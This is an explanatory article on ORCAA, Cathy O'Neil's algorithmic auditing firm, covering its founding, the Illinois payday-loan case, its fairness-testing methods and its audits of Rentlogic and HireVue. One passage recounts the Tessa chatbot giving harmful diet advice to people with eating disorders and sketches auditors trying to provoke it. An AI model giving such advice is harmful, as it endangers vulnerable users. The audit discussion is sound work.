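# The founding, history and business model of ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's algorithmic auditing firm

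## How Cathy O'Neil came to found an algorithmic auditing firm

ORCAA, short for O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, is a small private consultancy that examines automated decision systems for unfairness and other harms. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil started it in New York in 2016, the year she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a bestselling attack on how companies and governments use scoring models. She is its chief executive, with Tom Adams as chief operating officer and general counsel and Jacob Appel as chief strategist. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement to a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) listed regulators, state and federal enforcement agencies and private companies among its clients. Most of that work is confidential, so the account of the firm's founding comes largely from O'Neil, though some of it can be checked against outside records.

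### What an algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit examines how an automated or rule-based decision system works, whom it could harm and how to measure that harm. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD's competition committee, O'Neil (2023) reduced this to asking for whom a system fails. A hiring algorithm may do well on average and still turn away qualified people. An auditor working under anti-discrimination law would want to know, for example, whether that happens more often to women than to men. The answer also depends on where the system is used. O'Neil's example is a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which helps a patient when a doctor has it but can lose the same person a job when an employer does. Audits of these two uses would look very different.

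Nobody has settled what an algorithmic audit must include. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* called on the audit industry to agree on goals and procedures. By then, the large consulting firms KPMG and Deloitte were already marketing their services. Because "audit" can refer to such different jobs, it helps to ask whom the auditor works for.

The owner of a system can have its own staff audit it. In a 2026 question to O'Neil, a vice president at Deutsche Bank mentioned the bank's own evaluation of its AI models for bias, fairness and accuracy. Staff auditors can access the code and data, but their employer decides what to do with the findings.

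Alternatively, an algorithm's owner can hire an outside auditor, which is the service O'Neil mainly set out to sell. The contract gives the auditor access to the algorithm, but it can also keep the results private. O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times in December 2016 that she would want to sign a non-disclosure agreement and would not write up what she found.

An outsider with no contract can use only the data it can obtain, but can publish what it likes. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. O'Neil did not consider this a full audit because she thought ProPublica had not looked closely enough at what the different parties wanted. The police worry about releasing someone who will offend again, while civil rights activists worry about jailing someone who would not, and she thought the two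 groups had to weigh those errors against each other. Consumer Reports (2022) was more hopeful about audits by public-interest researchers, arguing that they can show the public and regulators how algorithms work and where they may discriminate.

### Finance, advertising and the book

O'Neil began as an academic. As a professor at Barnard College in New York, she published research in arithmetic algebraic geometry, according to EDUCAUSE's *Cathy O'Neil*. Amstat News' *Cathy O'Neil* (2023) dates her move into finance to 2007, just before the credit crisis. She went first to the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and then to RiskMetrics, a firm that measured financial risk.

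The second job influenced her later business. She told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that nobody wanted a better risk model, because "nobody actually wants to know what their risk is." On the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she explained that the big banks had little reason to care because the government was bailing them out.

O'Neil also drew a lesson from the credit ratings on mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out of a pool of home loans. Rating agencies gave many of these bonds their top grade, AAA. O'Neil calls those grades mathematical lies that propped up the housing market and helped turn it into a huge bubble. On this view, a bad rating system does more damage than having none, because people rely on the grade and stop examining the underlying loans. A certificate of fairness could likewise lead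 people to stop examining an algorithm. When she set up ORCAA, she therefore made improving auditing standards half of its purpose, alongside helping clients avoid lawsuits and trouble with regulators.

In 2011 she left finance to work as a data scientist in online advertising, and says she expected to stop doing harm. She had also joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of the financial industry, and credits her colleagues there with teaching her to ask who holds power and who usually suffers from bias. This changed how she saw her own work. Tailored advertising, she told the Los Angeles Times, helped for-profit colleges find vulnerable single black mothers and sell them online courses that left them in debt with a useless education. She was building the technology that made this targeting efficient, though she did not work for such a college.

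*Weapons of Math Destruction* generalised from cases like this, arguing that a scoring model becomes dangerous when it is widely used, secret and capable of doing harm, and that its mathematical form discourages people from questioning it. "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics," O'Neil wrote. One of her main cases was the value-added model, which graded New York schoolteachers on their students' test scores. She asked the city's education department for the source code but did not get it, and found that nobody in the city had access to the formula or could explain the scores to the teachers. Her argument depends little on how complex a model is. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that some tools for predicting reoffending are questionnaires with the points added up. In 2026 she put more weight on accountability and choice, because nobody in particular has the job of catching errors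 and the people being scored cannot opt out.

### The Illinois payday loan case

According to ORCAA, O'Neil has been an independent data science consultant since 2012, and her clients have included the Illinois Attorney General's Office, which can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. The office had her work on a case about a payday lender, a company that makes small, short-term loans at high cost. She says it is one of the few jobs she is allowed to discuss.

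According to O'Neil, the lender made borrowers buy a fake insurance product with their loans, and its employees forgot how the business ran once they had to testify. But she had all the data and could reconstruct from it how the company treated its customers. Illinois capped interest at around 36% a year, and she put the effective rate above 500% when the compulsory insurance was included. She could also show that the product did not act as insurance, because it was never used.

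O'Neil does not name the lender, but her description fits a suit that Lisa Madigan, then attorney general of Illinois, brought in 2014 against CMK Investments, which traded as All Credit Lenders. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Costly Loans Are Drawing Attention from States* summarised press coverage of the suit, in which Madigan accused the company of steering people into loans with insurance products they did not need or could not use. Judge Sara Ellis's 2014 ruling in *People Of The State Of Illinois v. CMK Investments, Inc* gives the details of the charge. The ruling does not mention O'Neil, so the identification is an inference, but a strong one, because the state, the compulsory product, the rate cap and the size of the charge all match her description.

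Ellis was deciding whether the suit could go ahead, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to those allegations, All Credit Lenders introduced a revolving credit plan in March 2011, typically for $100 to $2,000. It disclosed an interest rate of 18% to 24% but also required an "account protection fee". In return, it would suspend interest and the fee for up to twelve months if the borrower lost a job or government benefits. Under the 18% agreements, the fee was at least $10 for every $50 outstanding, every two weeks, so someone who owed $800 paid at least $160 every two weeks on top of the interest. The minimum payment covered only interest and fees, so paying just the minimum never reduced the debt.

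These terms allow a check on O'Neil's figure. Ten dollars on fifty is 20% per two-week cycle, and a year has 26 such cycles:

20% × 26 = 520% a year in fees, or 538% with the disclosed 18% interest.

"More than 500%" is, if anything, low, because other customers paid more. Under the 24% agreements the fee was $11 or $15 per $50, which brings the total to 596% or 804% by the same calculation. One borrower, Cheryl Wooden-Wolf, borrowed $450 at the $11 rate in November 2012 and had paid about $900 by the time she cleared the loan three months later. At 24% alone, her interest would have been $27.

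That rate was illegal only if the fee counted as interest. Without the fee, the loan cost 18%, well under the 36% limit for the company's type of licence. All Credit Lenders argued that the fee was "debt suspension coverage", which federal rules treat separately from interest, and that it had disclosed the fee properly. Ellis found that the Illinois statute could be read to count a periodic fee of this kind as interest, which would put the plan over the limit. She let the claim proceed and left the question of whether the fee benefited borrowers for later fact-finding.

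The suit ended in a $3.5 million settlement, JD Supra reported. O'Neil says that a "killer little graph" convinced the judge that the company had to pay its customers back, and that she then helped work out the restitution. She describes both a forced settlement and a judge's order, which are compatible because a court can enter a settlement as a binding decree. Her account is the only evidence of the graph's effect. The 2014 ruling came too early for the court to weigh any statistical evidence, and she does not describe in the interview what the graph plotted.

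O'Neil counts the lender as "essentially an algorithm" because it was a company following rules, though no sophisticated software was involved. She likes to say that she audits bureaucracies. The case also gave her access to the company's data, which outsiders without a contract seldom have, even though she was working for its opponent.

It bothered O'Neil that her metric of harm, which had persuaded a court, went unused once the case closed. Another attorney general with a similar case would have to hire her, or someone like her, to build it again from new data. Other lenders still weren't measuring anything. She concluded that every lending company should have to publish the figure each quarter, much as companies file financial statements, and that employers could report in the same way on whether their hiring algorithms favour one sex or race. She thought regulators did not ask for this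 because they did not know how, and that ORCAA would show them. By the time of her 2023 OECD note, she had developed the idea into a procedure for listing the potential harms, defining a metric for each, and then deciding who reports it, how often, what level is acceptable and what happens if the audit finds a problem.

### A company without clients

O'Neil announced ORCAA on her blog on 22 July 2016. She had a web page and had filed as an S-corporation, a form of US company whose owners pay tax on its profits as personal income, but she had no clients and was looking for a logo (O'Neil, 2016, *Auditing Algorithms*). When a reader asked why she had picked that form, she replied that it was cheaper to file in New York state.

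The book followed in September. In 2026 she said she had started ORCAA in October 2016, when the book came out. The blog post is better evidence for the founding date, since she wrote it at the time and it records a filing already made. She may have begun seriously looking for business in October, but she has not explained the difference.

The July plan had two stages. ORCAA would begin as a consultancy and "eventually, if all goes well," become a more formal auditing firm with open methodologies and toolkits. The methods themselves were still to come, and O'Neil asked her readers for suggestions. That day she was studying a technique known as Oaxaca's decomposition, in a paper on the health of poor and nonpoor children in Vietnam. It splits the gap between two groups into two parts. If an outcome is simply an input *x* multiplied by a coefficient *b*, the gap between groups 1 and 2 is

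*b*₁*x*₁ − *b*₂*x*₂ = *b*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂(*b*₁ − *b*₂).

The first term on the right is the part due to the second group's worse attributes. The other is the part due to worse coefficients, meaning that the same attributes earn the group less. O'Neil wrote that both matter for a credit score because the weights could discriminate and so could the choice of inputs, which is why the law bars race and gender from credit scoring. She also noted that this technique, like many others she was studying, can detect a problem without showing how to fix it.

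One reader, who worked in predictive analytics at a global company, saw a large untapped market. The company bought models from outside consultants but could not inspect them in full, and the reader wanted a third party to judge whether the models were rigorous without exposing the consultants' secrets. O'Neil expected the same techniques to work for that too.

O'Neil was relying mainly on employers' fear of the law. She expected them to learn from her book that their hiring algorithms might break anti-discrimination rules, and to hire her to keep them out of trouble. In 2026 she said this had "not really" happened. She gave the starting date as October 2016 and added that her listener could see where this was going, apparently referring to Donald Trump's election the following month and the weaker enforcement companies could then expect.

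By December she still had "zero clients", she told the Los Angeles Times, though a number of people were thinking about hiring her. She said companies were living in an "era of plausible deniability", in which they did not want to know that their data was racist and were so far getting away with not knowing. In her view, only legal risk, a threat to their reputation or overwhelming public demand would change that. She had met the same problem at RiskMetrics, but now she was trying to build a company on the hope that customers would behave differently. In the same interview she mentioned other possible clients, people who believed that an algorithm had judged them unfairly and wanted help proving it. She would eventually help found a nonprofit, OCEAN, for such cases.

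O'Neil says she made a sales visit to the health services company Optum soon after she started the firm. She says she warned executives that their algorithms might be racist, given the history of poor care for black patients in the United States, and that they declined to pay her to think about it. Optum's account of the meeting may differ. The press later reported on racial bias in an Optum algorithm.

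She gave the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch a similar explanation in *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions of what it means not to be racist*. She said she had been telling large employers that they would be responsible if a hiring algorithm went wrong, but that "they simply don't think they really would be." The business model needed legal or regulatory standards before it could work. ORCAA had produced public-facing documentation for only one audit, of the apartment-building rater Rentlogic, and she said the firm had very little leverage to ask for more. She still wanted auditors to publish their methods and results regularly, which was hard to reconcile with the non-disclosure agreements she had been ready to sign in 2016. An auditor can publish its methods and still keep its clients confidential, but that is much harder if it also publishes results.

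Interest picked up in May 2018, when Wired and MIT Technology Review both covered the firm. MIT Technology Review presented ORCAA as a chance for businesses to test their algorithms for fairness, with an examination that covered the software's programmers, the training data and the output. A week later, O'Neil (2018), in *ORCAA featured in MIT Technology Review*, wrote that the two pieces had brought in "a bunch of inquiries" and added, "Fingers crossed." She did not say how many inquiries there were, who made them or whether any had led to paid work.

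## The firm's people, services and methods

ORCAA is still a very small firm, with three core staff and nine affiliates listed on its website. O'Neil provides the mathematical expertise and the public profile. Tom Adams, the general counsel, is a New York lawyer with more than 25 years' experience who has represented banks and given expert testimony about the financial crisis. This background is useful because ORCAA helps to build legal cases. Jacob Appel carries out audits and designs the tests. He previously worked at the Behavioral Insights Team, where he advised state and local governments on "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour, and on testing them with randomised experiments.

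Neither Adams's nor Appel's joining date is public. Appel has said only that O'Neil created the company and that he joined it. The image files on ORCAA's site date Adams's portrait to August 2019 and Appel's to June 2021, so each had probably joined by then. They could have joined much earlier, since O'Neil's portrait also dates from August 2019, three years after she founded the firm. Appel calls O'Neil his "business partner", which might mean that he owns part of the company or just that they run it together.

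Most of the affiliates have main jobs elsewhere. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, worked on cases of bias in facial recognition and on a framework that companies can use to audit their own systems. Meredith Broussard is a data journalist at New York University who wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*. Betty O'Neil, Cathy's mother, is a retired professor with two patents from her work on Microsoft's database software. ORCAA does not list which projects the affiliates have worked on or how it pays them, so their biographies suggest what expertise it can call on but not how much work it can regularly take on.

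### Three lines of work

In a December 2023 interview with Paola Cantarini, *Entrevista com Jacob Appel*, Appel described three kinds of work that ORCAA does. In what the firm calls a voluntary audit, a client invites ORCAA to audit an algorithm the client uses, usually because it fears legal trouble or damage to its reputation. ORCAA also works for state attorneys general who suspect a company of breaking the law. For example, if a student lender used AI to decide on applications, ORCAA would help the state work out what a violation of fair lending law would look like in the lender's data. The third kind of work is for regulators, who need tests they can apply to a whole industry. Appel said the firm had worked with two state-level insurance commissioners over the previous year.

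The client list on ORCAA's site consists of logos, which indicate some relationship with each organization but not what ORCAA did for it. The logos are those of the hiring software company HireVue, Rentlogic, the engineering companies ABB and Siemens, Consumer Reports, Amsterdam, the Illinois Attorney General, Washington State's Department of Licensing, Colorado's Department of Regulatory Agencies and the insurance department of Washington, D.C.

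Other evidence shows how about half of the organizations on the logo list were involved with ORCAA. HireVue and Rentlogic commissioned audits of their own systems. So did the skincare brand Olay, though its logo is not on the list. Uber's logo is also missing, but the company published an ORCAA report on its AI governance in 2024. Colorado and Washington, D.C. are among the regulators. The D.C. department announced in *Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Protects Residents from Auto Insurance Bias* (2022) that ORCAA was assisting a review of car insurance.

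The Illinois logo belongs with the investigations, but the payday loan suit predates ORCAA. O'Neil's biography lists both Consumer Reports and the Illinois office as her own clients, so either logo could refer to work she did before she founded the firm. ABB, Siemens, Amsterdam and Washington State are harder to classify. Public bodies can be voluntary clients too, as when a city commissions an audit of its own software.

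### What clients can buy

ORCAA's main product is the algorithmic audit, which covers one system in one use and ends in a written report recommending ways to measure and reduce the risks. A client with a narrower question can buy statistical testing on Pilot, ORCAA's cloud-based analysis platform, and receive either a bias audit report, which shows whether outcomes differ across groups, or a custom analysis. The firm also advises organisations on how to govern the AI they use. ORCAA's *Services* lists some products of this advice, including risk management documents and reports on vendors whose AI the client is thinking of buying. The firm also runs workshops and trains in-house audit teams. It partners with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation to help health software developers meet federal reporting rules.

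ORCAA calls setting up continuous monitoring "cockpit design." O'Neil argues that the owner of an AI system needs dials that show when something is going wrong, just as a pilot does even in a well-tested plane. Each dial shows a metric for one possible harm, with a "redline" at the worst acceptable value.

Choosing the dials takes some thought because different measures of the same problem can disagree. In O'Neil's example, a hiring algorithm scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, and managers then choose whom to interview. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare average scores, the share of women in each tier or the share who get interviews. If managers interview only people in the high tier, a small difference in average scores could hide a large difference in interviews. O'Neil would consider putting all three measures on the panel.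 *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, distinguishes a dial that warns from one that triggers an intervention.

### Filling in an Ethical Matrix

To decide what to measure, ORCAA uses an Ethical Matrix, a table with a row for each group of people affected by a system and a column for each concern. The firm adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. The auditors first establish who uses the system, on whom, and to make what decision. They then ask representatives of each group how the system could fail them and how it could help them. The representatives do not need to know how the software works.

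MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in which ORCAA explains its methods, has a simple example. A payments company uses an algorithm to spot fraud, blocks any payment the algorithm flags and freezes the customer's account. In words, the matrix looks like this:

| | An honest payment is blocked | A fraudulent payment gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major problem | Indifferent |
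| Payments company | Moderate worry: lost business and complaints | Direct harm |

A company looking only at its own row would put most of its effort into catching fraud, and might accept many false alarms. The customers' row shows how those alarms harm customers. The table also misses the concerns of any group it leaves out. This simplified version, for instance, omits shops, which lose sales when an honest payment fails.

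The auditors then colour the cells. Red means someone could suffer grave harm or the system would break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow means a lesser concern, and green means the system serves that group well. They choose a colour by estimating how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, using existing data where they can. They then consider how to trade off errors that affect different groups.

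In the same article, ORCAA sketches a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. The sketch is a thought experiment, done without the interviews a real audit would need. ORCAA gives users with eating disorders their own row, separate from other visitors, because bad advice could worsen their illness. It marks that risk red, along with the association's risk of losing the public's trust. Each red cell needs at least one test. For example, auditors could try to provoke Tessa into giving toxic advice and could check its ordinary answers against a list of correct ones. The sketch shows how the matrix leads to particular tests, but it is weak evidence that an audit would have caught the problem, because the right red cells are easy to identify after a scandal.

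"The matrix shows you who is in power," O'Neil said in DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, though she acknowledged that the approach might not be perfect. In a voluntary audit, the client also has power over the matrix because it pays the people who choose the rows and colours.

### Explainable Fairness in numbers

Many of the concerns in a matrix are about whether a system treats one group worse than another. For these, ORCAA uses a procedure it calls Explainable Fairness, which O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024) presented in a law review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*. The auditors choose an outcome and a protected class, which is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. They measure the outcome for each group. If the difference is large, they ask whether a legitimate factor explains it, account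 for that factor and measure again.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer, which interviews 300 of the men and 180 of the women. A common measure of the gap is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group:

18% ÷ 30% = 0.60.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least four-fifths, or 0.80, so these figures would raise a concern. The employer replies that it prefers applicants with a professional credential, which 500 of the men and 200 of the women hold. The auditors therefore split the applicants:

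| | Men | Men interviewed | Women | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 500 | 250 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Without it | 500 | 50 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Men and women with the same credential status have the same chance of an interview, so the impact ratio in each row is 1. In the Oaxaca decomposition, which O'Neil was studying when she announced the firm, the whole 12-point gap comes from a difference in attributes, in this case the credential. The share of men with the credential is 30 percentage points higher than the share of women, and having it raises the chance of an interview by 40 points, which gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

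If the employer had interviewed only 70 of the 200 women with the credential, their interview rate would have been 35%, compared with 50% for equally qualified men. The ratio among credential holders would have been 0.70, and the employer would have had to offer another explanation or accept that its process was unfair.

### Who decides what is legitimate

This arithmetic is evidence of fair treatment only if the credential is a fair requirement. If the job does not need it, or if women have had less chance to obtain it, accounting for the credential hides the discrimination.

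ORCAA illustrates the problem with FICO scores, the credit scores that American mortgage lenders use. Black and Hispanic people have lower scores on average. A lender would say the score measures creditworthiness and is therefore a legitimate reason to turn someone down. But mortgage payments have long counted towards FICO scores, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and white families are more likely to own homes partly because of past racist lending practices. ORCAA takes no side and calls the dispute "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem."

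At a 2023 meeting of actuaries covered in Actuarial Review's *Bias, Risk and Regulation*, O'Neil said that defining bias was "a question for regulators" and that it was up to them to determine the legitimate factors. This is reasonable when a regulator is the client. But a voluntary audit may involve no regulator, and the client paying for it has the most to gain from a generous list of factors.

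The firm has tried to make the decision less arbitrary. A balancing test for car insurance by O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, compares how useful a factor is with how closely it tracks race. The outcome is the loss ratio, the amount an insurer pays out in claims divided by what it collects in premiums. For each proposed factor, the regulator would calculate

*R*² of the factor as a predictor of the loss ratio ÷ *R*² of race as a predictor of the factor,

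where *R*² is the share of variation that a regression explains. The factor passes if this quotient is high enough and the bottom number is low enough. The accepted factors together must also not predict race too well. O'Neil left all of these thresholds blank for regulators to fill in. In a note on the slides, Appel worried about the value of the car, which insurers would insist on including and which might be closely correlated with race. He thought they would have to allow it, perhaps on the ground that it had a clear causal effect on costs, and added, "But we need to figure this out."

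The test could also mislead in other fields. In the invented hiring data, the credential explains about 20% of the variation in who gets an interview, and sex explains about 10% of the variation in who has the credential, which gives a quotient of about 2. But the credential predicts interviews because the employer prefers people who have it, so an employer could raise the quotient by giving the credential more weight. To find out whether the preference is justified, the auditors would need evidence on how well people with and without the credential do the job.

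### Inferring race from a name and address

For these tests, the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. Job applicants may state their sex, but insurers, for example, generally avoid recording their customers' race. Auditors often estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed for fairness testing. In September 2023 ORCAA and the law firm DLA Piper held a conference on such methods, which Appel, Borden and colleagues summarised in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*.

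BISG makes two guesses and combines them. US Census tables give the racial make-up of everyone with a certain surname, and of everyone in a small area called a block group. If *r* is a racial group, *s* the surname and *g* the block group, then Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*r* | *g*) ÷ *P*(*r*).

The last term is the group's share of the whole population. Both guesses already reflect that share, so the formula divides by it once to avoid counting it twice. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst calculates the right-hand side for every group and scales the results to add up to 1.

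In an invented example, people with a certain surname are 60% white, 35% Black and 5% other, and a person with that surname lives in a block group that is 30% white, 60% Black and 10% other. The country is 60% white, 12% Black and 28% other. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its share of the block group, then dividing by its share of the country, gives 0.30 for white, 1.75 for Black and about 0.02 for other. After scaling, the person has an 84.6% probability of being Black, 14.5% of being white and 0.9% of being in another group. The analyst can label the person Black, or keep the uncertainty by giving them a weight of 0.846 in the average for Black people and 0.145 in the average for white people. The analyst can also label only people whose probability for one group is above a threshold, such as 75%. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong labels but leaves more people out.

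The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Errors in the Census data also affect the results. If a table wrongly records no Hispanic residents in an area, the formula gives everyone there a zero chance of being Hispanic, whatever their surname. The surname table also leaves out rare names. It covers 97% of Black Americans but only 86% of Asian Americans, so the method has to rely on address alone more often for Asian Americans. A variant called BIFSG adds first names, and a validation study on mortgage applications found it slightly more accurate, with the largest gains for Black applicants.

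Labelling errors can hide discrimination. Suppose the two groups in the hiring example were racial groups and an auditor mislabelled a random tenth of each. The apparent interview rates would be 28.8% and 19.2%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.67. Real errors are not random, however, and Appel and colleagues say it is an open question when BISG might exaggerate a gap instead. They suggest trying several methods on the same data. They cite a study of Uber riders in which five methods gave different estimates of the size of each disparity, but at least four of the five always agreed on its direction.

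ORCAA says that Pilot can infer race and sex for clients who do not have this information, but it does not name the method. BIFSG is a likely candidate because O'Neil used it in her car insurance example, and the regulators ORCAA assisted in Colorado and Washington, D.C., also used it. There is no public confirmation that Pilot uses BIFSG or the original BISG.

Pilot protects privacy with what ORCAA calls a "double firewall": the client never sees the race inferred for any individual, and the analysis platform never receives names or addresses. Presumably, a separate step converts the names and addresses into probabilities of race. A company can therefore learn whether its system disadvantages a racial group without keeping a file on its customers' race, which removes one excuse for not checking.

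### Consulting and software

One of ORCAA's stated principles is "AI Ethics cannot be automated." The firm holds that no universal checklist for audits is possible because harms depend on how a system is used. It promises to tailor a tool to each client rather than "repurpose what worked in another setting." Appel applies this to large language models too. He does not think anyone can audit ChatGPT as a whole, because helping a doctor with a diagnosis and writing an employee review carry different risks and need separate audits.

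O'Neil's list of what an audit requires includes a review board representing the people affected, experts in the field, perhaps specialists in experimental design, statisticians and help from the client's own data scientists. Much of that work has to be repeated for each new use of an algorithm. This approach is sensible for auditing but awkward for a business, because the firm can grow by hiring more people or charging more, but later audits may take nearly as long as the first.

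Pilot, by contrast, can run the same test on many companies' data at little extra cost once someone has chosen the groups, the outcome and the legitimate factors. The principle allows for this, since ORCAA accepts that an audit for a specific purpose may be repeatable. The best opportunities arise where a law already specifies these choices, as with the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. In her 2022 slides, O'Neil described a larger role, in which Pilot or a similar platform would test a whole industry and show its regulator the "stragglers". This kind of examination is narrower, because a statistical test can find a gap in interview rates but not a harm that nobody has thought to measure. The interviews for an Ethical Matrix are meant to find such harms.

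ORCAA does not publish its fees, revenue or headcount, and no outside figures are public. Its website lists twelve people, but nine are affiliates who may work for it rarely or without pay. The firm has not disclosed how many customers its Pilot software has, so it is impossible to tell whether Pilot has changed the economics of the business or remains a sideline to the consulting.

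## Audits paid for by the company under audit

The client of a voluntary audit provides payment and access in return for advice and sometimes an endorsement it can show to the public. The contract settles which system ORCAA examines, what the auditors must keep secret and who may publish the results. Wired's *Want to prove your business is fair?* (2018), reprinted by the Brazilian legal technology association AB2L, gave several reasons why companies agreed to be audited. Many expected regulators to require audits eventually and wanted an early look at them. An audit might also prevent a lawsuit or serve as marketing, like an "organic" sticker on milk.

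The client also gives up the "plausible deniability" that O'Neil had complained about in 2016. In The Markup's 2021 article *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, she said lawyers feared losing it if she found a problem they couldn't fix, and that this was the most common reason she didn't get a job. So the companies that do hire ORCAA are probably more confident in their systems than most, or more willing to change them.

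### Rentlogic's seal

Rentlogic grades the maintenance of every rental building in New York City from A to F, using public records of complaints and violations. Its founder, Yale Fox, needed both landlords and tenants to trust the grades. Landlords were hostile at first, according to Brick Underground's *A startup that rates apartment buildings drew the ire of landlords* (2018). Tenants had reason to distrust the grades because Rentlogic's income came from landlords, who could pay for an inspection and a plaque showing their grade. The Real Deal's *Rentlogic adds advisory board to weigh in on landlord ratings* (2018) put the average price at about 20 cents per apartment per month.

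Fox heard O'Neil speak in the autumn of 2017, met her for coffee and became her first client for an external audit. Over four months she reviewed how Rentlogic had designed its algorithm, collected the data, tested the code and maintained the system. She interviewed Fox and the programmer in charge. Her Ethical Matrix had rows for building owners, renters, the company and city officials. The completed matrix had a few yellow boxes and no red ones, so she gave Rentlogic ORCAA's first seal of approval.

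She also recommended automated checks to stop new data from corrupting the existing records. After another discussion, about whether inspectors might be biased or take bribes from owners, Fox began watching the inspectors' reports for suspicious patterns. Wired mentions no interviews with tenants or landlords. If O'Neil did not speak to any, the lack of red boxes mostly reflects what she and the company thought those groups would worry about.

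*This logo is like an “organic” sticker for algorithms*, which ORCAA excerpted on its website, described the seal as a mark that an algorithm is "accurate, unbiased, and fair". O'Neil was more cautious. When Wired asked whether an auditor might consult the wrong people or ask the wrong questions, she replied, "This is a subjective thing." She was more worried that companies were not having these conversations at all.

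The seal helped Fox raise money. He said one investor was impressed that he had even thought of getting an audit, which suggests that the investor cared more about whether there was an audit than about what it found. Rentlogic sold certificates to the landlords it graded while buying one from ORCAA, so both firms had the conflict of interest that O'Neil had criticised in credit-rating agencies. The Real Deal also reported that she would audit the algorithm every year. Repeat audits can catch later changes to a system, but the auditor also risks losing a regular fee if it displeases the client.

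### HireVue's hiring assessments

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and assess job applicants. ORCAA audited one use of the software in April and May 2020 and wrote an eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), which HireVue released in January 2021.

The audit covered pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including those recruited on college campuses. HireVue's algorithms analysed recorded interview answers and performance in games, then scored each candidate on eight competencies, such as communication and dependability. In the use ORCAA examined, the employer ranked candidates by these scores, interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and sent the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict a result the employer chooses, such as sales or performance reviews.

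ORCAA asked whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and concluded that they did. That does not show that high scorers do the job better, and a model that closely matches human reviewers' scores will also reproduce their prejudices. HireVue's checks for score gaps between groups could reveal some of that prejudice, but only for groups it had data on, and it often had no data on religion or disability.

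The auditors talked to HireVue's data science, psychology, legal and product teams. Outside the company, they consulted one HireVue client, an AI fairness researcher and three organisations representing neuro-atypical and minority candidates. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, later said that ORCAA had interviewed job candidates, but the report does not list any individual candidates.

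HireVue was already testing its models for bias before ORCAA arrived. It compared the pass rates of different groups in two ways, using the four-fifths rule to judge the size of a gap and a statistical test to judge whether chance could explain it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women pass an assessment. The impact ratio is

49% ÷ 60% = 0.82,

which is just above the 0.80 line. But the statistical test gives

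*z* = (0.60 − 0.49) ÷ √(0.545 × 0.455 × 2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.9,

where 0.545 is the overall pass rate and anything above 1.96 is significant at HireVue's 5% level. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. HireVue would not release an assessment that failed both tests. When the evidence was partial, as it appears to be here, it would recommend that employers not use the assessment to reject people and would try to reduce the gap or gather more data. Employers could presumably ignore the recommendation.

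The audit's clearest effect was a change in how HireVue scored very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue's software had been sending about 5% of videos to human scorers because they contained too little for the algorithm to work with. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue checked that its training data had enough such answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA did not report whether these candidates got better or worse scores after the change.

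Other concerns were still open. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It had "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through, and it planned to survey job-seekers about their willingness to take one. Of the 20 separate steps in the report's tables, six had begun or finished before the audit, HireVue had completed four since, five were in progress and five were only planned. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on the status of these steps without checking it.

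### What HireVue told the public

In its press release, HireVue (2021) said the audit had found that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" when it came to fairness and bias. ORCAA's own sentence was the same except that it began "The assessments", meaning the pre-built ones it had audited. HireVue's substitution makes the conclusion sound as though it covers everything the company sells. In the next sentence, HireVue does mention early-career hiring, but calls it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one.

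HireVue told The Markup that the press release had specified the scenario and that anyone could read the report. Zuloaga said the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but ORCAA did not endorse that claim in the report.

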